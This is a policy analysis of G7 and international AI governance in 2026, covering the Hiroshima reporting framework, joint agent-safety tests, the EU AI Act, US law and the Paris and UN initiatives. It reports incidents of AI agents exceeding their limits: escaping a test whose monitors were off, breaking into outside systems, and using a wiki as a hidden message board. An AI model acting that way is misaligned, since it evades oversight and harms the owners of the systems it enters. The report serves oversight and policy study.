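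The United States takes over the presidency in January 2027 and inherits the unresolved question of the high-level group. The cybersecurity working group has the most orderly handover, since the agencies planned a second meeting in autumn 2026 to review progress and finish their work before the change of presidency. The talks on comparing risk assessments, which were supposed to begin under France, will need American support to get much further.

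Washington is in the best position to make a high-level group work, because it can reach the American developers more easily than any ally can. It may also need one least, since Anthropic has already promised to warn it quickly. A high-level group would at least have given the allies someone to call after the June order. That is a good reason for them to want one, though it may also make Washington reluctant.

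The United States would also benefit, because criminals may use a method against Japanese or European companies before they use it against American ones, and the Japanese or European governments will see the evidence first.

Some of the work does not depend on who holds the presidency. Countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process will meet in Tokyo on 17 and 18 February 2027, and Canada and Britain can continue their current work. Solomon has also raised AI safety with G20 countries. Britain, which chairs the G20 in 2027, has promised to put AI at the centre of its programme, so Canada may raise the stability board there. France could still prepare a list for the high-level group before the end of December, with one named official and a telephone number for each government, without needing agreement on a new body.

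## Can voluntary reports and shared tests change what AI developers do?

Voluntary reports and shared tests can change a little, mostly inside companies that were already willing to discuss safety. The October statement relies on voluntary work with developers, and on existing reports, tests and standards, to prevent incidents. Several leading developers publish reports under the G7's framework, but nobody checks what they write. Governments' joint tests have improved testing methods but put little pressure on any company. The European Commission can apply far more pressure because it has been able to inspect models and fine their developers since August 2026.

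### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023. That December the digital ministers adopted a framework with two main texts, a set of guiding principles for everyone who designs, builds or uses advanced AI and a code of conduct for developers. The code lists 11 actions, including reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping users recognize AI-generated content.

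At first the G7 had no way to tell whether developers followed the code. In March 2024 the ministers promised to create one, and the OECD tested a questionnaire that summer, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The reporting framework opened in February 2025 with 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects ranging from risk assessment to AI's benefits for society.

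The G7 overstates this process by calling it monitoring. Companies fill in a form, and the OECD publishes their answers. The OECD states on the page listing the reports that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them. A company that stops reporting faces no penalty.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic answered

Both companies filed their first reports on 15 April 2025. They answered the same questions very differently.

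| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How do you classify risks? | By type, likelihood and impact, with capability levels that trigger safeguards | See our Transparency Hub |
| How do you test a model before it leaves development? | Human and automated attacks on the model, with outside experts | See our Transparency Hub |
| Do you use incident reports, including other organizations'? | "yes" | "yes" |
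| When do you test in secure environments? | For unreleased models, sensitive data and some simulated attacks | See our Transparency Hub |

According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" capability level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. Before launching GPT-4o, the company asked more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, to look for ways to make the model misbehave. OpenAI also warned that a model's behavior can change over time, so old risk scores may need checking again.

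Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly refers readers to the company's own website. This saves work and keeps the information in one place, but a company can change its website at any time, so later readers may not find what it said when it filed the report. Anthropic gave a fuller answer about sharing information on incidents. It had signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities.

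The one-word answers on incident reports are the least informative, because a company that reads an incident database once a year and one with a team working on it every day could both truthfully answer "yes".

In its 2025 answer about secure testing, OpenAI described restricted access, audit logs and security monitoring. In July 2026 its agents escaped from a test for which the company had not switched on its usual monitors. The answer may well have been accurate when OpenAI wrote it. But companies describe their general practice in these reports, so a reader cannot tell whether a company followed that practice in a particular test.

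A company can also leave out an incident. On 5 September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed a case in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers had exposed the case after finding about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) explained that the agents had used such sites as improvised message boards. OpenAI then promised to publish rules for disclosing misaligned behavior, though the G7 questionnaire had already been asking companies since 2025 whether they report incidents publicly.

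### Who is in, and who is missing

The OECD published 19 reports in April 2025, and the total under the first version of the framework eventually reached 25. It published 31 reports under version 2.0 on 2 October 2026 and four more by 19 November. Most of the organizations that submitted them do not build frontier models. They include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a preparatory school in South Korea.

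| Developer | First version | Version 2.0, by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Probably reported |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Amazon | Reported in October 2025 | Pledged, but no report |
| Mistral | No report | Pledged, but no report |
| Meta, xAI | No report | No report |

It is unclear whether Google is on the OECD's list, because one American entry has no name. The first round, in which Google took part, has a similar blank.

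No British or Italian organization appears in either round. France had none in the first and nine of the 31 in October, probably because the French presidency promoted the framework at home. 春夏冬 notes that Japan had seven both times, so the growth came from other countries.

In May, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organizations that had pledged to report using the new version, but fewer than half had done so by late November. Nine of the original 25 had not filed a new report either, though the OECD encourages yearly updates but doesn't require them, and some of their previous reports were barely a year old.

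### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, the day before the digital ministers met in Paris. The new version keeps the seven sections but replaces many of the open questions with a mix of multiple-choice and written-answer questions, according to the Japanese communications ministry. Model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI can now focus on the questions that fit their role. The new version also covers AI agents and lets respondents refer to tools in an OECD catalogue.

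The six-person travel agency could probably complete this version in an afternoon if most of its answers were "not applicable". The OECD wanted small firms like this to take part. But their participation makes the total number of reports a poor measure of progress on frontier risk, because 50 more reports from travel agencies would matter less than one from Meta.

Multiple-choice answers are easier to compare, but they can leave out more detail. If five developers tick a box for testing by outside experts, readers still need to know how long the experts had and whether each developer acted on what they found. Bogen and colleagues had asked for a mix of structured and open questions, guidance for different roles, more numbers and better verification. The OECD adopted the first two but still does not verify the answers.

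### Critics and defenders of the reports

Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports from the first version, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practice, ten combined that with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. So a customer comparing two suppliers might read about a whole company in one report and a single product in the other.

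Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have. The researchers suggest that these companies prefer to control what they disclose through their own documents.

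The same study also found that writing a report can help a company spot gaps and settle who is responsible for what. In the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participants similarly said that reporting improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. I find this internal benefit the most believable, because it does not depend on anyone outside the company reading the report. But the evidence is still the companies' own account, and neither assessment measured whether a report had led a developer to delay a release or add a safeguard.

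Participants strongly objected to ranking the reports, which they said would punish honesty and discourage others from joining. They have a point, because a developer that admits to three weaknesses would look worse than one that admits to none, although it may well be safer. But if nobody compares the reports, a careful developer gains little from publishing a good one. Independent checks would help with both problems, since a developer that hid its weaknesses would risk being found out.

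Another argument for the framework is that it can reach companies in countries with few rules on AI. India's Infosys, for example, has filed twice. Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines, so the Japanese reports contain information that companies could otherwise withhold. A further argument is that voluntary reporting can help prepare for legislation by showing which questions companies can answer. California now requires large frontier developers to publish documents quite similar to their OECD reports.

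Disclosure may be shifting from public to private reports, though. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* examined 13 organizations and found uneven progress in publicly documenting their models' effects. It warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favor private disclosure. Governments need private reports for sensitive incidents, but customers and researchers cannot learn from them.

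### What the measurement network has tested

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links public bodies that test AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network confirmed its new name and a narrower focus on the science of testing at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

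Members have published three joint testing exercises. Singapore, Japan and the UK led one of the earlier ones, which examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

The third exercise, on AI agents, is the most relevant to the October statement. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes its two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which members gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Such a task might test whether the travel agency's agent would give a customer's passport details to a stranger who asked in Kiswahili.

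The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tests. One model reached about 57% in its best language, and the other reached about 35% in its best. In an earlier exercise that tested conversation, models had scored as high as 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

The members also used two other models to judge the agents' behavior. The models' verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. Developers and governments increasingly use AI to grade tests that are too large for people to read. A regulator that relied on such a model could pass an agent that a human reviewer would have failed.

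In the cybersecurity part, led by the UK, three members tested two downloadable models. Doubling the text an agent could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. But the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. A government that missed such faults could underestimate how dangerous a model is.

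These are useful lessons about testing, and the members said their main interest was method. They did not name the models, so no developer had to account for a poor result. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not listed as a participant in this exercise.

The work was also concentrated in a few countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied the published roles of all ten members and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from labeling data to designing tasks, but no document shows it running a model. The paper argues that an evaluator is independent only if it can choose its tests, run them, publish the results and repeat them later. Most members have not shown in these exercises that they could do all four.

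In July 2026 the network published its first guide to good practice, which covers tests that a computer can grade automatically. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) explains how to choose a test, get a model's best performance out of it and check automatic grades against human ones. But it leaves out several kinds of test that matter most for the risks the ministers discussed:

- how an AI agent behaves over a long task with access to tools
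- how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to what it can do
- how well a model's safeguards withstand deliberate attack
- how much a model helps a person do something harmful

The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Automatic tests were a sensible place to start, since new testing organizations will probably begin with them. For now, the guide offers little help to a government worried about loss of control.

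A national institute has more direct influence when it works with developers on its own. OpenAI signed voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes in August 2024, and the British institute helped test the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 before its launch. An institute that finds a weakness before launch can still persuade the developer to fix it. But the developer decides how much access to give the institute and whether to wait for the results before releasing the model.

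### Standards bodies and the OECD working party

Standards organizations have written more about how companies should manage AI than about what a frontier model must withstand. The best-known example is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for policies, responsibilities and internal checks. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it complies, which goes further than the Hiroshima reports. However, the certificate covers the company's management and does not show that a particular model is safe.

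ETSI has set basic cybersecurity requirements for AI systems, which could help protect models from theft and tampering. CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems and missed their original 2025 deadline. Standards bodies are slow because they work by consensus among many experts, and frontier models can change several times before a standard is finished.

Developers help write these standards. OpenAI said in its 2025 report that it contributes to ISO's work on risk management and to several groups at NIST, the American standards agency. The companies know the technology best, but they have an interest in rules they can easily meet.

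The OECD's working party on AI governance brings together government officials. The OECD's most relevant work is its common form for recording AI incidents, but neither the working party nor the OECD can make a developer fill it in.

### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

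| | Hiroshima reports | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Volunteers | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Large frontier developers |
| Who can check | Nobody in particular | European Commission | State attorney general, through the courts |
| Cost of refusing | None | Fine, or limits on sales | Up to $1 million per violation |

The Act also applies to companies that avoid voluntary schemes. Meta has filed no Hiroshima report and refused in 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice, but it must still meet the Act's requirements to offer its models in Europe.

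The Commission may soon put these powers to a serious test. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents broke into outside systems during tests. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). This may depend on whether a model was already on sale when the developer tested it. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers would not cover some of the most worrying behavior so far, which occurred in developers' own tests. The October statement covers the period before release, but it has no legal force.

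### Where American law stands

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, but the June order against Anthropic showed that the federal government can still act drastically, using export controls designed for other purposes. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026).

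That inquiry could give voluntary statements more weight. If a company publicly promises a safeguard and does not use it, a consumer protection agency may treat the promise as deceptive. It is unclear whether the commission is looking at the Hiroshima reports, but it could, because they are public and signed by the companies.

California has gone further with SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow those plans. Developers still write most of their own rules, much as they do in a Hiroshima report, but the state can sue them for such statements.

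California's law and New York's similar one may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could also replace them with a federal law. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, strong federal legislation became much more likely after the November elections, though Trump would still have to sign it.

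### How convergent are the "convergent approaches"?

The October statement says that G7 members' jurisdictions are converging on several approaches. The convergence is strongest in documentation. Under the Hiroshima questionnaire, the EU code and California's law, developers describe how they identify serious risks, test for them and decide on safeguards. The OECD also found that organizations building highly capable models had adopted capability thresholds that trigger extra protection.

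European law probably explains part of this. In their first Hiroshima reports, companies emphasized EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, according to *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025). A developer that must prepare a risk assessment for the EU can reuse much of it elsewhere. Some of the apparent agreement between governments may therefore come from a few large companies sending similar documents to all of them.

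Testing methods are also becoming more alike. The network's guide builds on a NIST draft and refers to the EU code's requirement that developers' tests be valid and reproducible. NIST (2026) said that the members' early consensus reflected much of the American institute's work, and promised to keep advocating for US interests. A shared method could save developers from repeating the same test for every government, provided members accept each other's results.

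In May the ministers announced talks to make risk assessment frameworks more comparable, which suggests that the frameworks still differ. Members also disagree about who should have the final say. A developer can describe its safeguards in almost the same words to officials in Brussels, Sacramento and Tokyo, but those officials' powers differ if they find the safeguards inadequate. The EU can restrict the model's sale under its AI law, California can seek a fine only if the developer has broken its disclosure rules, and Japan can do little more than offer advice.

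## Can the G7 manage these risks without China and other countries?

The G7 can partly manage these risks without China, because most of the leading AI developers are in its member countries and its governments can warn each other about attacks. But it has little influence over what Chinese developers publish, and most of the countries that attackers can target are not members. In autumn 2026, Finland and Norway, then France, and then the UN Secretary-General tried to involve more governments. Neither the United States nor China has signed the Finnish-Norwegian or the French text, and the UN plan is still a proposal.

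### The case for starting with the G7

If the G7 governments agreed on a rule and wrote it into their own laws, it would cover the developers of nearly all the most capable models. A treaty with 190 parties would add few such developers outside China.

The United States also took part in the October discussion, though it did not sign the texts that other governments signed that autumn. In September, President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, he rejected global regulation of AI because he feared it would slow innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l’IA* (2026). The G7 is therefore one of the best places for an ally to discuss loss of control with American officials,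 but Washington has to accept every joint G7 text.

A small group is also better for sharing secrets. A warning about an unrepaired flaw is safer with eight recipients than with nearly 200, some of which might use the flaw themselves.

History offers some support for starting small. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, compared fifty older mechanisms of control and accountability and found that almost all began with one party adopting one rule without waiting for the others. However, the sample includes only mechanisms that came into being, so it cannot show how many small starts failed. One encouraging example is the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 set up in 1999, though it took a global financial crisis for the G20, which includes China, to expand it into the Financial Stability Board ten years later.

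### What the G7 cannot reach

China makes the strongest downloadable models, which in July were only four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. A G7 rule on testing before release could therefore keep a new hacking ability from criminals for some months, but probably not for years. That delay would still be useful because defenders could use it to repair their systems.

Many attackers also work from outside the G7, where its members' police can seldom arrest them. Anthropic, for example, blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the 2025 espionage campaign. Admitting more countries would not solve this problem, because a government that sponsors attacks has no reason to warn the victims.

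Most governments have no part in the G7's discussions. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in September, compared with three in 2017. Kenya's president signed the Finnish-Norwegian call that month, but the G7 invited Kenya in October only for the item on protecting minors. A hospital in Nairobi may run the same software as one in Lyon, but nobody in the G7 has a duty to warn the Nairobi hospital of problems with it. And if criminals try a new method in Kenya first, G7 governments may not hear of it until the criminals use it in Europe.

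A memo that Uppsala University (2026) presented in August proposes that mid-sized economies, or "bridge powers", pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to develop competitive frontier models. This would make them less dependent on foreign AI and improve their bargaining position after the June dispute over access to American models, but it would also add another frontier developer that needs supervision.

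### Three attempts to widen the circle

| | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | UN proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 21 September | 9 November | 23 November |
| Started by | Finland and Norway | France | Secretary-General António Guterres |
| Backers | Leaders from 20 countries, and the European Commission president | Nine countries and at least nine companies | Nothing to sign yet |
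| G7 countries among them | Canada, Germany | Canada, France, Japan, UK | – |
| On incidents | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | Rapid alerts and timely information | Openness about serious incidents and near misses |
| Main gap | No duties or dates | No deadlines or shared risk limits | No agreed text |

Canada is the only G7 country on both published lists of signatories, and Italy and the United States are on neither.

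The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that capable AI systems had recently been "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". Judging by 春夏冬's account, the October chair's statement contains nothing as direct. Canada, Germany and the European Commission had backed the call a month before the G7 meeting, which makes it more likely that the summer's incidents influenced the ministers' agenda.

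The leaders asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to judge the risks. But only governments can make testing mandatory, and no signatory promised a law. The leaders also wanted governments to develop common standards. They asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when models pass certain capability thresholds. This would go well beyond the G7's high-level group and be closer to Canada's idea of a new organization.

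### What the Paris Call adds

President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies as signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone were new. The Japanese company Sakana AI was missing, and it is unclear why.

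The versions also differ on verification, which would mean checking a company's claims instead of taking its word for them. In the Dutch version, as in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version leaves out verification.

France reused some of its G7 language. The signatories call the opportunities and risks of frontier models "inherently global", for almost the same reasons France gave as chair in October. This shows that the G7 can influence countries outside it by producing wording that a wider group later adopts.

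The signatories promised more on incidents than the G7 ministers had. They committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and called rapid alerts essential. These measures are meant to cover serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm, with information passing between governments, between companies, and between the two. The signatories were much less definite about the details. They "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They named no office to receive alerts and set no time limit for sending them.

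Developers made a firmer promise to build fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This would be relevant to cases like OpenAI's, in which the agents were still in testing, but it would not cover copies of downloadable models on other people's computers. For those models, developers only acknowledged the danger of *abliteration*, altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

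Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, whereas no developers signed the October statement. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth, which is fair because a signatory could break most of its promises without any other signatory being able to prove it.

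### A UN framework within a year

Guterres made his proposal in Bridgetown, at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados hosted. He asked UN members to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that a starting point could be agreement on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight.

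The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries need common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks. He wanted them to use two existing UN bodies, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives them all the same evidence, which could help countries that cannot test frontier models themselves.

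Unlike the G7 or France, the UN can offer every government a seat. Governments meeting in Bridgetown also wanted access to AI as well as protection from its risks. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of the chips that run AI. A framework that offered poorer countries only restrictions would probably attract few of them.

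A year is very little time for nearly 200 governments to negotiate, and the American position makes a binding result unlikely. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to decide how hard to push.

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). This may give countries a forum that already includes the United States and China but has far fewer members than the UN.

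### How Japan tries to reach other countries

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the Paris meeting that governments should discuss how to encourage innovation while dealing with risks. She said Japan aims to host an AI summit soon and hopes to advance cooperation under an "evolved free and open Indo-Pacific", according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*. Japan generally uses that phrase for work with like-minded partners, many of them wary of China, so Takaichi's plan may not lead to more cooperation with China.

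Japan reaches other governments mainly through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which has far more members than either the Finnish-Norwegian call or the Paris Call has signatories. In May the G7 digital ministers welcomed plans to bring in more developing countries. A separate Partners Community of companies and organizations supports the group's work and had 52 members in October, 春夏冬 reports.

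Membership in the group does not oblige a government to report incidents or answer warnings. Japan could make the group more useful by asking each government for an emergency contact and sending those contacts the G7's less sensitive alerts. A country that received useful warnings would have a reason to share its own. Even so, the group cannot replace talks with China.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

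Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington in late September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House referred to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council referred to "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two terms presumably mean the same thing, but an official deciding whether to send an alert would need a clearer definition.

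On 10 November Bessent said the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, and that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). The G7 ministers discussed similar subjects in October. A week after Bessent's statement, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether the talks planned for November took place.

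In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before an emergency happens. This makes sense because an official who receives a first-ever call about an escaped AI agent may suspect a trick or a disguised attack. Regular test messages between the two governments would make a real warning more believable. All three work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that is developing a resilient communications system for preventing conflicts.

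Other experts want more than warnings. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how frontier AI is developed and deployed in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Verification matters more between rivals than within the G7, because neither the United States nor China is likely to accept the other's word about an unreleased model.

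The channel gives the other G7 members no direct access to China. If China warned the United States about a model that criminals were using against Japanese companies, Japan would have to rely on the United States to pass the warning on. The G7 could ask the United States, during its 2027 presidency, to promise to share such warnings, at least when they affect other members.

### Would it be better to halt development?

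Some people consider these measures far too little. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it considers human extinction a real danger (ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*). Japan's Communist members of parliament have asked for a pause or ban on the most advanced AI. People who share ControlAI's view think faster incident reports would not address this danger, because a report helps only if people can still act on it.

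Their best argument rests on what the heads of the largest frontier laboratories said publicly in September, as McKee notes: AI was improving too fast, and none of them could slow down alone. If that is true, only governments can arrange a slowdown, and the G7's approach of voluntary cooperation with developers will not produce one. But the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, The Brussels Times reported.

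The usual objection to a halt in G7 countries is that it would let Chinese developers catch up with and then overtake their G7 rivals. Xi's call for AI to stay under human control is not an offer to halt development. A halt would also not stop criminals from using models they have already downloaded, and it could deny defenders better tools for finding flaws. The current American government would almost certainly refuse a halt.

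These objections are strong against a halt by the G7 alone, but weaker against an agreement that includes China, which is what campaigners for a global ban want. Such an agreement could let countries keep using existing models for defence while stopping the training of more powerful ones. Verification would be difficult, although the largest training runs need huge data centres that are hard to hide. Governments would also have to agree on which models are too powerful, and they have no common way to measure this yet.

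The thresholds in the Finnish-Norwegian call offer a possible middle course. Governments could let development continue but agree in advance to meet when a model passes a certain level of ability, and decide then whether to stop. That would require trusted tests, prompt reports from developers and a working channel of communication with Beijing. The G7 can help with the tests and reports, but communication with Beijing currently depends on the United States.
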